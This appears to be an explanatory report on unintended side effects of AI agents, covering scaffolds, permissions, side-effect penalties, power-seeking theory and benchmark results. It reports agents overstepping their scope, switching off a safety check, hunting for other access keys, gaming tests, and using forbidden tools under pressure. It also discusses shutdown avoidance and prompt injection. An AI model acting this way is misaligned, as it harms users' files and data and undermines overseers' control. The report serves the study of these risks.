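# Side Effects of AI Agents and the Pace of Their Development

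## What AI agents are and what counts as a side effect

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts on the world through tools, with little human direction. It can edit a file, send a message or run a program itself, whereas a chatbot only writes an answer for the reader to act on. Most current agents are built around a large language model, as chatbots are. The dominant kind is the coding agent, such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, which writes and runs software on the user's machine. Others handle email, shop, answer customers or do parts of scientific research.

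Because AI agents can change things, they can cause side effects. In this report, a side effect is a consequence of an agent's work that its user or developer did not intend and the task did not require. Researchers worry about these effects and, separately, about how fast agents are improving.

### The agent loop

An agent has two parts, a model and a scaffold. The model proposes what to do. The scaffold, which many engineers call a harness, is the ordinary software around the model. It puts together the text the model works from, carries out the model's requests, stores notes for later and enforces limits. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, adds the agent's surroundings: a task, and a workspace of files, applications, records and messages that the agent can alter.

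In each round, the scaffold gives the model the user's request, a description of the available tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model writes out some reasoning, called its chain of thought, and then a tool call, which is a structured request such as "list the files in this folder". The scaffold runs the call and adds the result to the record, which the model reads before making its next request. A session can go through hundreds of rounds before the model stops or the user steps in.

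The model never accesses the disk directly, so the hard limits on an agent are set in the scaffold or in the operating system beneath it. The choice of scaffold matters a good deal. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 500 harmless requests and counted the runs in which the agent did something outside the request's scope. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 did so in 27.7% of runs in one scaffold and 1.1% in another, which stops to ask before it continues.

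Permissions are rules that determine which tool calls can run. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) identifies three kinds of guardrail in six major coding agents: policies on built-in tools such as "read file", filters on the text of typed commands, and sandboxes. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions from affecting anything outside it. Scaffolds may also prompt the user to approve a step.

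Without such limits, an agent often inherits every privilege of the person or machine it works for, which *TClone* (2026) calls "ambient authority". Tasks need very little of this access. In *TClone*'s measurements, agents and humans touched a set of files orders of magnitude smaller than the whole filesystem. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international research agenda, instead recommends least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its current task needs.

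### A request to free disk space

Suppose a user types, "My disk is nearly full, please free up some space." The scaffold passes this to the model along with any standing instructions, such as a rule never to touch the photo archive. Things can already go wrong at this step, because the request does not say which files matter, and in a long session the scaffold compresses older text to make room, which may drop the rule about photos. Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 public reports of agents damaging or leaking files, or of flaws that would let them. In 28 of the reports an instruction was lost this way, and in 38 the model had the instruction in its context but did not follow it.

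The model outputs a request for a list of the largest folders, and the scaffold returns one. Looking through files is mostly harmless, although a broad search may open some that contain passwords. Whatever the agent reads also goes into the record that guides its next step, so an attacker can redirect the agent by planting instructions in a file or web page. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and it appeared in 21 of the 290 reports.

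The model now has to choose what to delete from a list that includes a download cache, some temporary files and an old-looking folder holding the only copy of a backup. Qu and colleagues tested four coding agents on a small version of this choice, using a folder with two pieces of rubbish, two project files and an old file containing the only copy of a company's live passwords. After a casual request to tidy up, three of the four agents deleted the password file. All three would have passed a test that checked only whether the rubbish was gone.

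Before the deletion runs, the scaffold may check it. A filter that reads the wording of a command cannot tell what a script called "cleanup" will remove. A human reviewer has the same problem many times a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably safe, as Anthropic says, so the approval rate alone does not prove that users are careless, but it gives little evidence that they examine the commands closely.

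A command can also do something the agent didn't intend. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and wiped the user's home directory, because "~" is command-line shorthand for that directory. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux describing a similar error with a temporary folder as an "honest mistake" by the model.

The result comes back showing 40 gigabytes free. The job is done by the only measure the user gave, and the model reports success. Xu and colleagues have a notation for what that measure misses. A run starts from a task *T* and a workspace *E*₀, and it ends with an outcome *O* and a changed workspace *E*ₜ. Side effects lie in the difference between *E*₀ and *E*ₜ, so a check that inspects only *O* will not find them.

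An agent can also use up disk space as a side effect of another task. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of agents on long computer tasks, describes an agent that noted about 398 megabytes of free space and then downloaded 372 megabytes of audio for a mixing job.

Zhong and colleagues blame a wrong goal in 76 of the 290 reports, a wrong scope in 50 and clumsy use of a tool in 27, with some overlap. The counts show that each of these causes occurs, but not how often, because people file reports when something has gone wrong, and 205 of the 290 came from bug trackers on one site, GitHub.

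### Three kinds of side effect

Researchers attach the label to three different things, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

Collateral damage is harm to something the task never mentioned, such as the deleted backup. It is hard to say what a request covers because nobody spells that out in full. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a test of coding agents, counts an outcome as unintended when the user did not ask for it, a careful and competent agent could have done the task without it, and it breaks a normal expectation of safety or context. For example, a task may require an agent to make a script executable, but not to let every user of the machine rewrite it.

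Qu and colleagues put a similar idea into symbols. Let *A* be the set of actions that a request authorises, openly or by implication. For an operation *op*, let *W* be what it changes, *R* what it reads, and *S* a list of sensitive places such as password stores. Then

overeager(*op*) ⇔ *op* ∉ *A* and (*W* ≠ ∅ or *R* ∩ *S* ≠ ∅).

In words, the operation is outside the authorised set and either changes something or reads something sensitive. The formula is exact, but deciding what belongs in *A* can take judgement because it includes the phrase "by implication". A second labelling of 50 runs agreed well, but not fully, with the first (Cohen's kappa of 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement).

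Overreach means that an agent knowingly acts beyond the scope or permissions it was given. "Knowingly" here means that the limit, or the lack of permission, was plain from the record the agent was working from, so the definition needs no theory of machine minds. The tidy-up case is collateral damage if the agent mistook the password file for rubbish, but overreach if its chain of thought identified the file as live passwords, outside the request, and it deleted the file anyway.

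Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the company's incident log. One agent hit a login error and, without asking, searched the machine's settings and configuration files for other access keys, which might have been meant for a different task. When a safety check failed, another agent reran the command with the check switched off. An agent can also overreach just by looking at data. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) distinguishes action overreach, such as phoning an airport when nobody asked for a call, from data overreach, such as reading someone's bank activity to help with a travel budget.

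Definitions of a side effect differ on whether harmless overreach counts. *VeriHarm-Bench* leaves out trivial outcomes, while *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes overreach even when it does no harm. In one example, a woman asks an agent which emails she could delete and finds that it has already deleted some promotional ones. The paper tested agents on 286 tasks where overstepping was technically possible but never necessary, and they overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. On matched tasks, the rate was 17.9% where overstepping would cause direct harm and 20.8% where it would not, so a test that scores only harm would miss a large part of this behaviour. This makes the broader definition more useful, even though it groups annoyances with disasters.

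Agents can also fail by being too cautious. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classed 498 of its cases (7.5%) as expanding scope without permission and 276 (4.2%) as taking a consequential step without asking. In another 81 (1.2%), the agent stopped to ask when it should have continued.

Like overreach, reward hacking happens in pursuit of the task. The agent scores well on the task's measure of success in a way the task's designers did not intend. Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour that earns reward more likely, and the reward often depends on an automatic check. A coding agent can satisfy the check by editing the tests until they pass, leaving the program broken. It may have stayed within its permissions, so tighter permissions would not have stopped it.

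The remaining kind of side effect is the externality, a harm or benefit that falls on people who took no part in the decision. For example, ten thousand agents looking for cheap flights could each check the same airline's website every minute and make it too slow for everyone else to use. Each agent would be doing what its user wants, and the fault would not appear in any single agent's log. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) warned early about harms to people whom neither developer nor user had considered, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists cascading failures and aggregate harms among the hazards of deploying many agents. There is less direct evidence on externalities than on the other kinds of side effect. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by a large international panel of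 experts, described as limited the evidence on collusion and correlated failures between agents.

### Misalignment and misuse

A side effect is an outcome, and misalignment is one possible explanation for it. A system is misaligned when what it tries to do differs from what its developers or users intend. Reward hacking is a mild form of misalignment, since the system pursues the score rather than the work the developer wanted. In the stronger form, the agent has a goal of its own.

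Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. The agent may be overeager and go further than the user would approve. It may make an honest mistake, such as treating a shared database as a test copy. An attacker may have hijacked it through prompt injection. Or the model may be misaligned in the strong sense, which Anthropic tests every model for but said it did not see in practice at the time. A deleted database looks the same from outside in all four cases, which makes incident reports hard to interpret.

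Misuse differs from a side effect because someone intends the harm. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, summarises the international report's category as cases where a person intentionally uses an AI system to cause harm or for criminal purposes. A fraudster's agent that defrauds people is working as intended. Prompt injection is a borderline case because the attacker misuses the agent, while its user suffers an effect they did not want. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, however, agents overstepped more often under everyday pressures (23.5% of runs) than under malicious instructions (17.6%).

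### From 2023 to late 2026

In 2023, before highly agentic systems had reached wide public use, Chan and colleagues described agency as a matter of degree. In their account, a system is more agentic the less the user must specify, the more directly it acts without a human in between, the more strongly it pursues a goal, and the further ahead it plans. They gave the example of a literature review, where a user with a search engine does nearly all the work, while an experimental system called WebGPT could take over some of it.

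Standard ways of connecting models to outside software followed, and agent use rose sharply in 2025. In February 2026 the international report still found that agents "reliably fail on longer tasks", but also that the length of software task they could manage had been doubling about every seven months. As of late 2026, leading agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Xu and colleagues say Codex and Claude Code can support work over several days with suitable organisation around them.

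The worry about pace would remain even if each new agent made fewer mistakes than the last. Longer tasks mean more steps between human checks, and wider access means that a rare error can do more damage. Tests, laws and working habits take time to develop, and they may be designed for agents that people have already replaced. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* holds that capabilities, deployment and revenues are rising faster than the ability "to measure and manage risks". Better agents might also judge the limits of a request better, but more reasoning alone does not seem to achieve this. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, agents overstepped in 19.3% of runs at low reasoning effort and 19.1% at high effort.

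### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Small choices in a study's design can greatly change its results. Qu and colleagues ran Claude Code on pairs of scenarios that differed only in whether the prompt spelled out what the user had consented to. The agent overstepped in 17.1% of runs without that passage and in none with it. Neither figure is the rate in ordinary use, where some users are explicit and most are not. But the comparison shows that the prompt's wording affects how often the agent oversteps, which no collection of incident reports could have established.

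| Kind of evidence | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Why a goal or training method would tend to produce an effect | Whether present agents show the effect, and how often |
| Controlled experiments | What an agent does under known conditions, and which conditions change it | The rate in ordinary use |
| Incident reports | That a harm has occurred outside the laboratory, and often by what route | How common it is, since nobody reports uneventful runs |
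| Observation of agents in use | What happens in real work among the users studied | Harms that nobody noticed; firm causes |
| Measurements of progress | How fast results improve on a given set of tasks | Whether the pace will last or carries over to untidier work |
| Studies of safeguards | How much a safeguard stops in a given test | Whether it will hold for later agents |
| Surveys and forecasts | What people expect, and how far they disagree | Whether they are right |
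| Studies of benefits | What agents save or add in the settings studied | Whether the gains outweigh costs to outsiders |

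## Theoretical arguments that agents will have unintended effects

Researchers predicted side effects years before language-model agents existed. Their central argument is that nobody can list everything that matters, and that an agent built to maximise only what is on the list has no reason to protect anything else. Most later work starts from the version of this argument in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016). That version concerns reinforcement learning, where a reward function assigns a number to each outcome.

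### The vase

Suppose a robot earns reward for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in the way. The reward function does not mention the vase. Mathematically, leaving something out is the same as valuing it at zero, so the robot will break the vase if doing so saves any effort.

Suppose a robot earns 10 points for delivering a box and loses 1 point for each step. A four-step path runs through a vase, and a six-step path goes around it. The short path earns 10 − 4 = 6 and the long one 10 − 6 = 4, so the robot breaks the vase. The owner might value the vase at a thousand points, but the reward doesn't include that value. If the designer adds a penalty *p* for breaking the vase, the short path earns 6 − *p*, and the robot goes around only when *p* is more than 2. With a penalty of 1.5, the robot still breaks the vase, because the short path earns 4.5.

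A designer who thinks of the vase can add it to the reward, but Amodei and colleagues doubted that anyone could do this for every socket, wall and piece of furniture a robot might damage. They also expected accidental changes to do more harm than good on average, because people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. They expected the problem to grow as agents became more autonomous and worked in more complicated settings.

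The argument describes an agent that knows only its reward function, but language models have learned much more. Thorstad (2026) makes this point in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* against a more alarming example than the vase, in which a machine told to find a quick cure for cancer gives everyone tumours so that it can test drugs. When he proposed this plan to GPT-4o, the model refused on moral grounds. But a refusal in conversation is weak evidence of what a model does with tools. *TheMCPCompany* (2025) tested agents on Microsoft's Azure cloud service, where GPT-5 mistakenly and irreversibly deleted a virtual machine.

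GPT-5's mistake does not confirm the 2016 argument either. An agent may break a vase because its objective gives the vase no weight, or because it failed to notice the vase. Amodei and colleagues were writing about the first problem, and a better objective would not stop an agent from overlooking things. For today's agents, their argument applies most directly to training. If a coding agent is rewarded for passing tests, the reward gives no weight to anything the tests don't check.

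### Penalising change in general

Designers who cannot list every object an agent should leave intact could instead penalise any change it makes to its surroundings. Amodei and colleagues considered penalising an agent's "empowerment", a measure of how precisely its actions control what happens next, but recognised that this could give absurd results. A button that cuts off the power to a million homes adds only one bit of empowerment, because the agent can only press it or not press it. An agent might also smash a vase to remove the option of smashing it later.

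An outright ban on irreversible changes fails too, because some tasks need them. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the example of an omelette, which requires broken eggs. They use a graded penalty instead:

total reward = *r* − *β* · *d*(*s*; *s*′)

Here *r* is the reward for the task, *s* is the current state of the world, *s*′ is a baseline state, *d* measures how far *s* is from *s*′, and *β* sets how much that distance counts. The reward for making an omelette can be large enough to outweigh the penalty for breaking eggs, but the reward for saving two steps is too small to outweigh the penalty for breaking a vase.

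Their measure of distance, relative reachability, is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states:

*d*(*s*; *s*′) = (1/|*S*|) Σₓ max(*R*(*s*′; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0)

|*S*| is the number of possible states, and *R*(*s*; *x*) is how readily the agent can get from *s* to *x*, on a scale from 0 (impossible) to 1. Imagine that the room has 20 possible states, ten with the vase whole and ten with it broken. Breaking the vase puts ten states out of reach for good, so *d* is 10/20, or 0.5. The penalty must exceed 2 to change the robot's path, so *β* must exceed 4.

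Some earlier methods checked only whether the agent could return to the baseline. Breaking one vase makes that impossible, so the agent could then break a hundred more without further penalty. Relative reachability penalizes further damage, though less each time. If two vases can each be whole or broken, breaking one makes half of the combinations unreachable, and breaking both makes three-quarters unreachable.

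Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced reachable states with achievable goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, adds a set of extra goals that the agent does not pursue but must stay able to pursue. The reasoning is that a broken vase or a ruined machine gets in the way of many different goals, probably including the one the designer should have written down. For a state *s* and an action *a*,

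penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σᵢ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

reward(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) − *λ* · penalty(*s*, *a*) / scale(*s*)

*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the most reward the agent could collect under extra goal *i* if it took action *a* now, and ∅ means doing nothing. The scale term cancels the arbitrary units of the extra goals, and *λ* has the same role as *β*.

The vertical bars denote an absolute value, so the penalty applies when the agent gains ability as well as when it loses it. A penalty on losses alone would allow an agent to hide from its operators to stay switched on, because hiding leaves it better able to pursue nearly any goal. In tests on small grids, Turner and colleagues picked the extra goals at random, and as few as five were enough to produce cautious behaviour, although none of them described a side effect.

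The simplest version failed a test in which the agent would be shut down unless it disabled an off-switch within two steps. The method compared disabling the switch immediately with doing nothing for one step, after which the agent could still disable it. The gain therefore appeared to be only one step of activity, and the penalty was 1. Compared with actually shutting down, the gain was 250, because each step in the test counted for 0.996 as much as the one before. The remedy is to simulate several steps of inaction after each choice, which requires a model of how the world will respond.

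### Choosing what to compare with

Every penalty of this kind needs a baseline, and the obvious choices create bad incentives. If the baseline is the world as it was at the start, the agent is penalized for changes it did not cause, so it has a reason to prevent them. Krakovna and colleagues built a small simulated restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. Because eating the sushi is irreversible, an agent with this baseline takes it off the belt before the customer can eat it.

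An inaction baseline compares the world with how it would be if the agent had never acted. This solves the sushi problem, but it can lead the agent to undo its own work. In another example, the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off the belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. The agent therefore does best by collecting its reward and then putting the vase back on the belt to break.

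Turner and colleagues proposed comparing each action with doing nothing at that step. This removes the reason to undo the rescue, but it can also remove the reason to clean up. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes an agent that opens the front door to go shopping, which could let in wind that knocks over a vase. The agent is penalized for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door, and closing the door does not reduce the penalty.

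Lindner and colleagues point out that inaction may not even be safe, as when an agent is driving on a motorway. The size of a change is also a poor measure of its harm. In another of their examples, an agent running a chemical plant is penalized for the mass of waste it releases, so it prefers releasing a small amount of toxic waste to releasing a larger amount of oxygen. Fixing this requires specifying which changes are bad. This objection is more serious than the problem with baselines, because the point of a general penalty was to avoid having to specify them.

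Choosing the penalty's strength, *λ*, is also difficult. If it is too low, the penalty has no effect, and if it is too high, the agent does nothing. Lindner and colleagues warn that if a designer lowers *λ* in fixed steps, the agent may go straight from inaction to unsafe behaviour. In the grid tests by Turner and colleagues, reaching the goal ended the episode, so the agent could no longer pursue any of the extra goals, and any *λ* above 1 therefore stopped it from finishing.

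### From grids to language-model agents

These methods suit worlds with few enough states to list. The state of a coding agent's world includes every file it can edit and every account it can use, and nobody can calculate the best achievable score from that state for even one extra goal, let alone the 30 that Turner and colleagues used by default. Users also describe the task in a sentence, not as a reward function. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the structure of the formula but replaces the calculated values with scores from several weaker overseers, such as smaller language models.

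Other practical work still focuses on irreversible actions but drops most of the mathematics. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, lets providers label their tools as read-only or destructive. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that the standard treats these labels as advisory, and mentions a separate system, POLAR, that blocks calls that are hard to reverse. Both labels and blocks bring back the omelette problem, because deleting a file may be irreversible whether the file is rubbish or the only copy of a backup.

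*Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025) has the agent map out the causes and effects of its options before it acts. This made agents safer in the paper's tests, but the map's accuracy is limited by the model's knowledge of the field, and a prompt injection can corrupt it. Lindner and colleagues had earlier suggested that an agent ask its designer for feedback when the penalty is high. This is easy to apply to agents whose user is available, as long as the questions are rare enough for the user to read them.

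### Incomplete objectives under pressure

The vase argument shows that an agent may do some damage while pursuing its goal. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines when an incomplete objective leaves people worse off overall than if they had never switched the agent on. In its model, a person cares about *L* features of the world but can specify only a smaller number, *J*. More of any feature is better, but limited resources force trade-offs between them.

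One of their examples is a system that recommends content on a website. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being, but they reward only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. Because resources are limited, the squares of the four scores cannot add up to more than 100. The table shows one possible path from invented starting scores.

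| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Rewarded total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the true total rises, because the site had neglected revenue and engagement. Past the midpoint, each further gain in revenue and engagement is smaller than the loss it causes in diversity and well-being. The rewarded total still rises, so the system keeps going until the true total is lower than when it started. A designer who watched only the rewarded total would see steady improvement.

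Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under two conditions, optimising any incomplete objective eventually leads to this kind of decline, whichever features the objective names and whatever method the machine uses. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, as tends to happen when each feature brings diminishing returns. Second, at least one unnamed feature must be able to fall a long way. The loss in the table is modest, but for any outcome, however bad, the theorem guarantees a worse one if an unnamed feature can fall far enough.

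The theorem also assumes that the machine keeps optimising a fixed objective for as long as any improvement is possible. An agent that frees 40 gigabytes of disk space and then stops is far from meeting this assumption. Training comes closer, since developers may repeatedly push a model towards the same measures. An agent told to raise a company's sales every day for a year would also come closer.

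The model includes ways to avoid this problem. If the machine leaves every feature missing from its objective exactly as it was, any gain on the objective is a real gain, but the machine must then protect things that nobody has named. People can also revise the objective as they go, which works if the machine doesn't waste resources or change the world too quickly for them to react. If the machine might do anything, the policy with the best guaranteed outcome is to switch it off at once. The condition on speed is a theoretical reason to worry about agents that act quickly, but it doesn't address how quickly developers release better ones.

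A small error in an objective can do as much harm as an omission. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers an objective that is correct except that it gives a small reward for reaching a useful intermediate stage. Suppose reaching the real goal gives a reward of 100 but then sends the agent back to wait for about 10,000 steps, and the designer mistakenly adds a reward of 5 per step at the intermediate stage. Pursuing the real goal yields about 0.01 per step on average, so the agent stays at the intermediate stage forever.

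Thorstad describes an experiment in which training produced a similar result. An agent that had learned to open chests with keys kept collecting keys when they were plentiful and ignored the chests. He doubts that a language model would make this mistake, since any current model can explain what keys are for. His argument is reasonable for obvious cases, but it is less reassuring for a proxy such as passing tests, which a model can recognise as a proxy and still pursue because training rewarded it.

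### Resources, power and shutdown

A more ambitious argument is that we can predict some of an agent's behaviour without knowing its goal. Whatever an agent is trying to do, it will probably do better with money, information and access than without them, and it will achieve little after someone turns it off. Researchers call gaining these resources and avoiding shutdown convergent instrumental goals, an idea developed by Steve Omohundro (2008) and Nick Bostrom (2012). Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses Stuart Russell's summary: "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The agent in Anthropic's log that searched for other access keys after a login error fits this pattern on a small scale, since keys are useful for many tasks.

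Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned the idea into theorems based on counting in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Suppose that an agent will spend the rest of time in one of five states, one of which is shutdown, and that the states are worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 points in an unknown order. There are 120 possible orders, and shutdown is worth 5 points in only 24 of them. In the other 96, the best plan is to avoid shutdown. The theorems extend this to more complicated worlds. Under certain symmetry conditions, at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards favour keeping more options open as favour giving them up.

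The paper defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals:

POWER(*s*, *γ*) = ((1 − *γ*)/*γ*) · E[*V*\*(*s*, *γ*) − *R*(*s*)]

*V*\* is the best total reward obtainable from state *s* under a reward function *R*, and *γ* is the discount factor, the weight on each step relative to the one before. E is the average over many possible reward functions, and subtracting *R*(*s*) excludes the reward for the agent's current state. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. A state from which the agent can choose between two states to stay in has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

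The theorems cover agents that behave optimally in a finite world they can fully observe. Real agents are rarely optimal and see only part of their surroundings. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to carry over but have not proved it, and they acknowledge that designers do not pick reward functions at random.

Thorstad objects to the counting method. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, called Dreamland, in which the agent can only count sheep. If Dreamland has ten states and the other four are unchanged, Dreamland contains the best reward in 10/14 of all orders, and the same reasoning implies that most agents will go there and stay. Anyone who finds this conclusion silly has a reason to distrust the original count too, because it depends on how finely someone chose to divide the world into states.

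He also doubts that shuffling rewards reveals much about a trained agent. There are many more ways to harm an old lady at a crossing than to help her across, but a decent person does not prefer helping by luck alone. This reply is strongest if training reliably instils the values developers want, because the number of harmful possibilities is then irrelevant. If training often fails, that number may help predict what agents learn instead.

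Thorstad's most useful contribution is to separate three claims that are often conflated. The first is that power would help with most goals, the second is that most intelligent agents will seek it, and the third is that they will seek enough of it to disempower humanity permanently. The argument for catastrophe needs the third claim, which is much stronger than the others. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he does not rob banks, because he also cares about other things. He also cites work by Dmitri Gallow suggesting that disempowering people might close off some of an agent's options by leaving it with fewer others to deal with.

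Tarsney finds some truth in the idea of convergence but doubts that it can predict much. He proves that, without knowing something about an agent's goals, one cannot always predict from power which of two options it will prefer. A medical degree and a pilot's licence each let someone do things the other doesn't, so neither gives more power in general. The theory predicts more when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, which would serve almost any goal. It is therefore least informative about the ordinary agents now in use.

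Having a goal does not necessarily make an agent resist shutdown. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proves that any goal in a class it calls "basic" has a counterpart under which an agent accepts updates, and that under a stated condition an agent with this counterpart can achieve the original goal just as well. The proof does not establish whether training can instil such a goal. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested existing models by giving each one the same decision in two opposing roles, where a consistent model would make the same choice in both. The bias towards self-preservation was strongest when the difference in performance at stake was under 2%. A bias in close calls deserves attention, but it is much less extreme than the pursuit of global power.

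### Agency as a source of harm

In the arguments about vases and proxies, unintended effects come from a flawed objective. Chan and colleagues looked instead at four features that they say make a system more agentic: underspecification (leaving the method to the system), directness of impact, goal-directedness and long-term planning.

These features matter most in combination. A factory robot may run for months without an operator, but it follows a fixed routine and affects little beyond the product in front of it. An agent that chooses its own methods and uses them across other people's systems can cause harm where nobody thought to check for it.

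Chan and colleagues expect such harms to include delayed effects and effects that spread through society. They cite software that predicts what users will like, which can score well by learning people's tastes or by gradually shifting those tastes until they are easier to predict. No single recommendation does noticeable damage, and the change may take a long time to show. They also expect people to lose some of their collective power to make decisions, while a few organisations gain a great deal.

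This forecast describes kinds of harm but doesn't estimate how common they will be. Some experimental evidence supports the part about underspecification. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), agents made unauthorised changes in 38.8% of runs with ambiguous tasks and in 8.4% of other runs. Agents could avoid many such errors by asking, but *Small agents should know what their tools do* reports that none of its trained models learned to ask which contact the user meant when a request was ambiguous.

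One objection to the framework is that calling software an agent lets its makers escape blame. Chan and colleagues reply that employers can be liable for negligent hiring even though employees make their own choices. A harder problem is that the four features are also what people pay for; for example, an agent that needs instructions for every step saves little work.

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues ranked systems by how much control the user gives up. They argued that the risks to people rise as users give up more control, and concluded that developers should stop short of full autonomy. One reason to expect this pattern, given in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026), is that an agent can carry out harmful actions itself, without needing a user to do so.

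The risk from an agent depends on its access and the stakes as well as its autonomy. An agent that can act freely on a disposable copy of a project may do less damage than a closely supervised one with the password to a live database. Supervision can also be nominal, as the 97% approval rate for permission prompts suggests. A more defensible claim is that risk rises with autonomy when access and stakes stay the same. The tests by Qu and colleagues fit this claim, since the same model overstepped far less often in a scaffold that stopped to ask.

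In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argue that the danger of permanently losing control of AI comes from building systems that pursue goals and act on them. They propose a non-agentic alternative called "Scientist AI". One part would generate theories to explain observations, and another would use those theories to answer questions, with an explicit estimate of its uncertainty. Scientists could use it in research, and developers could use it as a check on agents.

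This plan is weak because developers can turn a question-answering system into an agent with little extra work. Tarsney observes that language models are not particularly agentic on their own, but developers can embed them in larger systems that are. Anyone with access to a Scientist AI could write a program that repeatedly asks it which action would best serve some goal and carries out the answer. The proposal therefore depends on controlling what people build around the model. A Scientist AI would also have to compete with agents that do the work themselves.

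In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) propose limiting agency while keeping some of its benefits. They would use a model's internal representations to measure how rigid its preferences are, how independently it operates and how persistently it pursues a goal. Regulators could then set different limits for different fields. Such limits are better suited to an agent that pursues a goal too persistently than to one that deletes the wrong folder, because an agent with little agency can still do damage if it has too much access.

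## Controlled experiments with one agent and with several

Theory can explain why an agent might ignore something its objective leaves out, but it cannot predict how often a given model will do so. Experimenters can measure this, at least under conditions they choose. The mildest tests, such as those by Zhang and colleagues and by Qu and colleagues, use everyday requests in which overstepping is possible but unnecessary. Other experimenters put agents at a disadvantage for following the rules, place them among hostile strangers, or have several agents share the work. Agents often overstep at much higher rates in these harder tests, but it is less clear what those rates imply for ordinary use.

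### A safe tool that never works

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents will use a tool they know is forbidden when the permitted one fails. Researchers from Scale AI, the University of Maryland and elsewhere built 979 scenarios in cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation (an AI system copying itself or gathering resources for itself). Each scenario gives the agent a job, a safe tool for doing it and a forbidden tool that would also work. The instructions name the forbidden tool and describe the harm it would cause. All the tools are simulated.

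The safe tool always returns an error and a notice that the agent's request did not cause it, so only the forbidden tool can finish the job. The agent has up to 12 turns before a message arrives that raises the pressure. There are 12 such messages, each more urgent than the last, and the senders rise from automated systems to executives and board members. Depending on the version, the messages concern a deadline, financial losses, shrinking resources, the agent's possible replacement, a chance to gain influence, or a lack of oversight. There are 5,874 tests in total across these six kinds of pressure. A run counts as a failure if the agent uses the forbidden tool even once.

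Sehwag and colleagues tested 12 models from 2024 and 2025, with three evaluation runs each. The table gives the failure rates of six of them, in per cent.

| Model | No pressure | Full pressure | Full pressure, harmless-sounding tool name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2 | 10.5 | 40.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6 | 12.2 | 47.1 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8 | 15.8 | 59.3 |
| GPT-4o | 4.7 | 46.1 | 61.4 |
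| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7 | 77.8 | 78.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1 | 79.0 | 84.3 |
| Average of all 12 | 18.6 | 46.9 | 64.2 |

For the last column, the researchers gave the forbidden tool a blander name. For example, "Force privilege escalation for log access" became "enable direct log access mode". The tool's function and the warning against it stayed the same, yet o4-mini used it almost four times as often. Much of that model's caution therefore depended on an alarming word in the name. The models used forbidden tools despite knowing the rules. When the researchers asked whether these tools were allowed, the models answered "no" in more than 99% of cases.

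The rise from 18.6% to 46.9% is not all due to pressure. The first figure covers one round and the second covers up to 13, so the agent also has more chances to slip. Suppose an agent had a fixed chance *q* of using the forbidden tool in each round. Its chance of using it at least once in 13 rounds would be

1 − (1 − *q*)¹³

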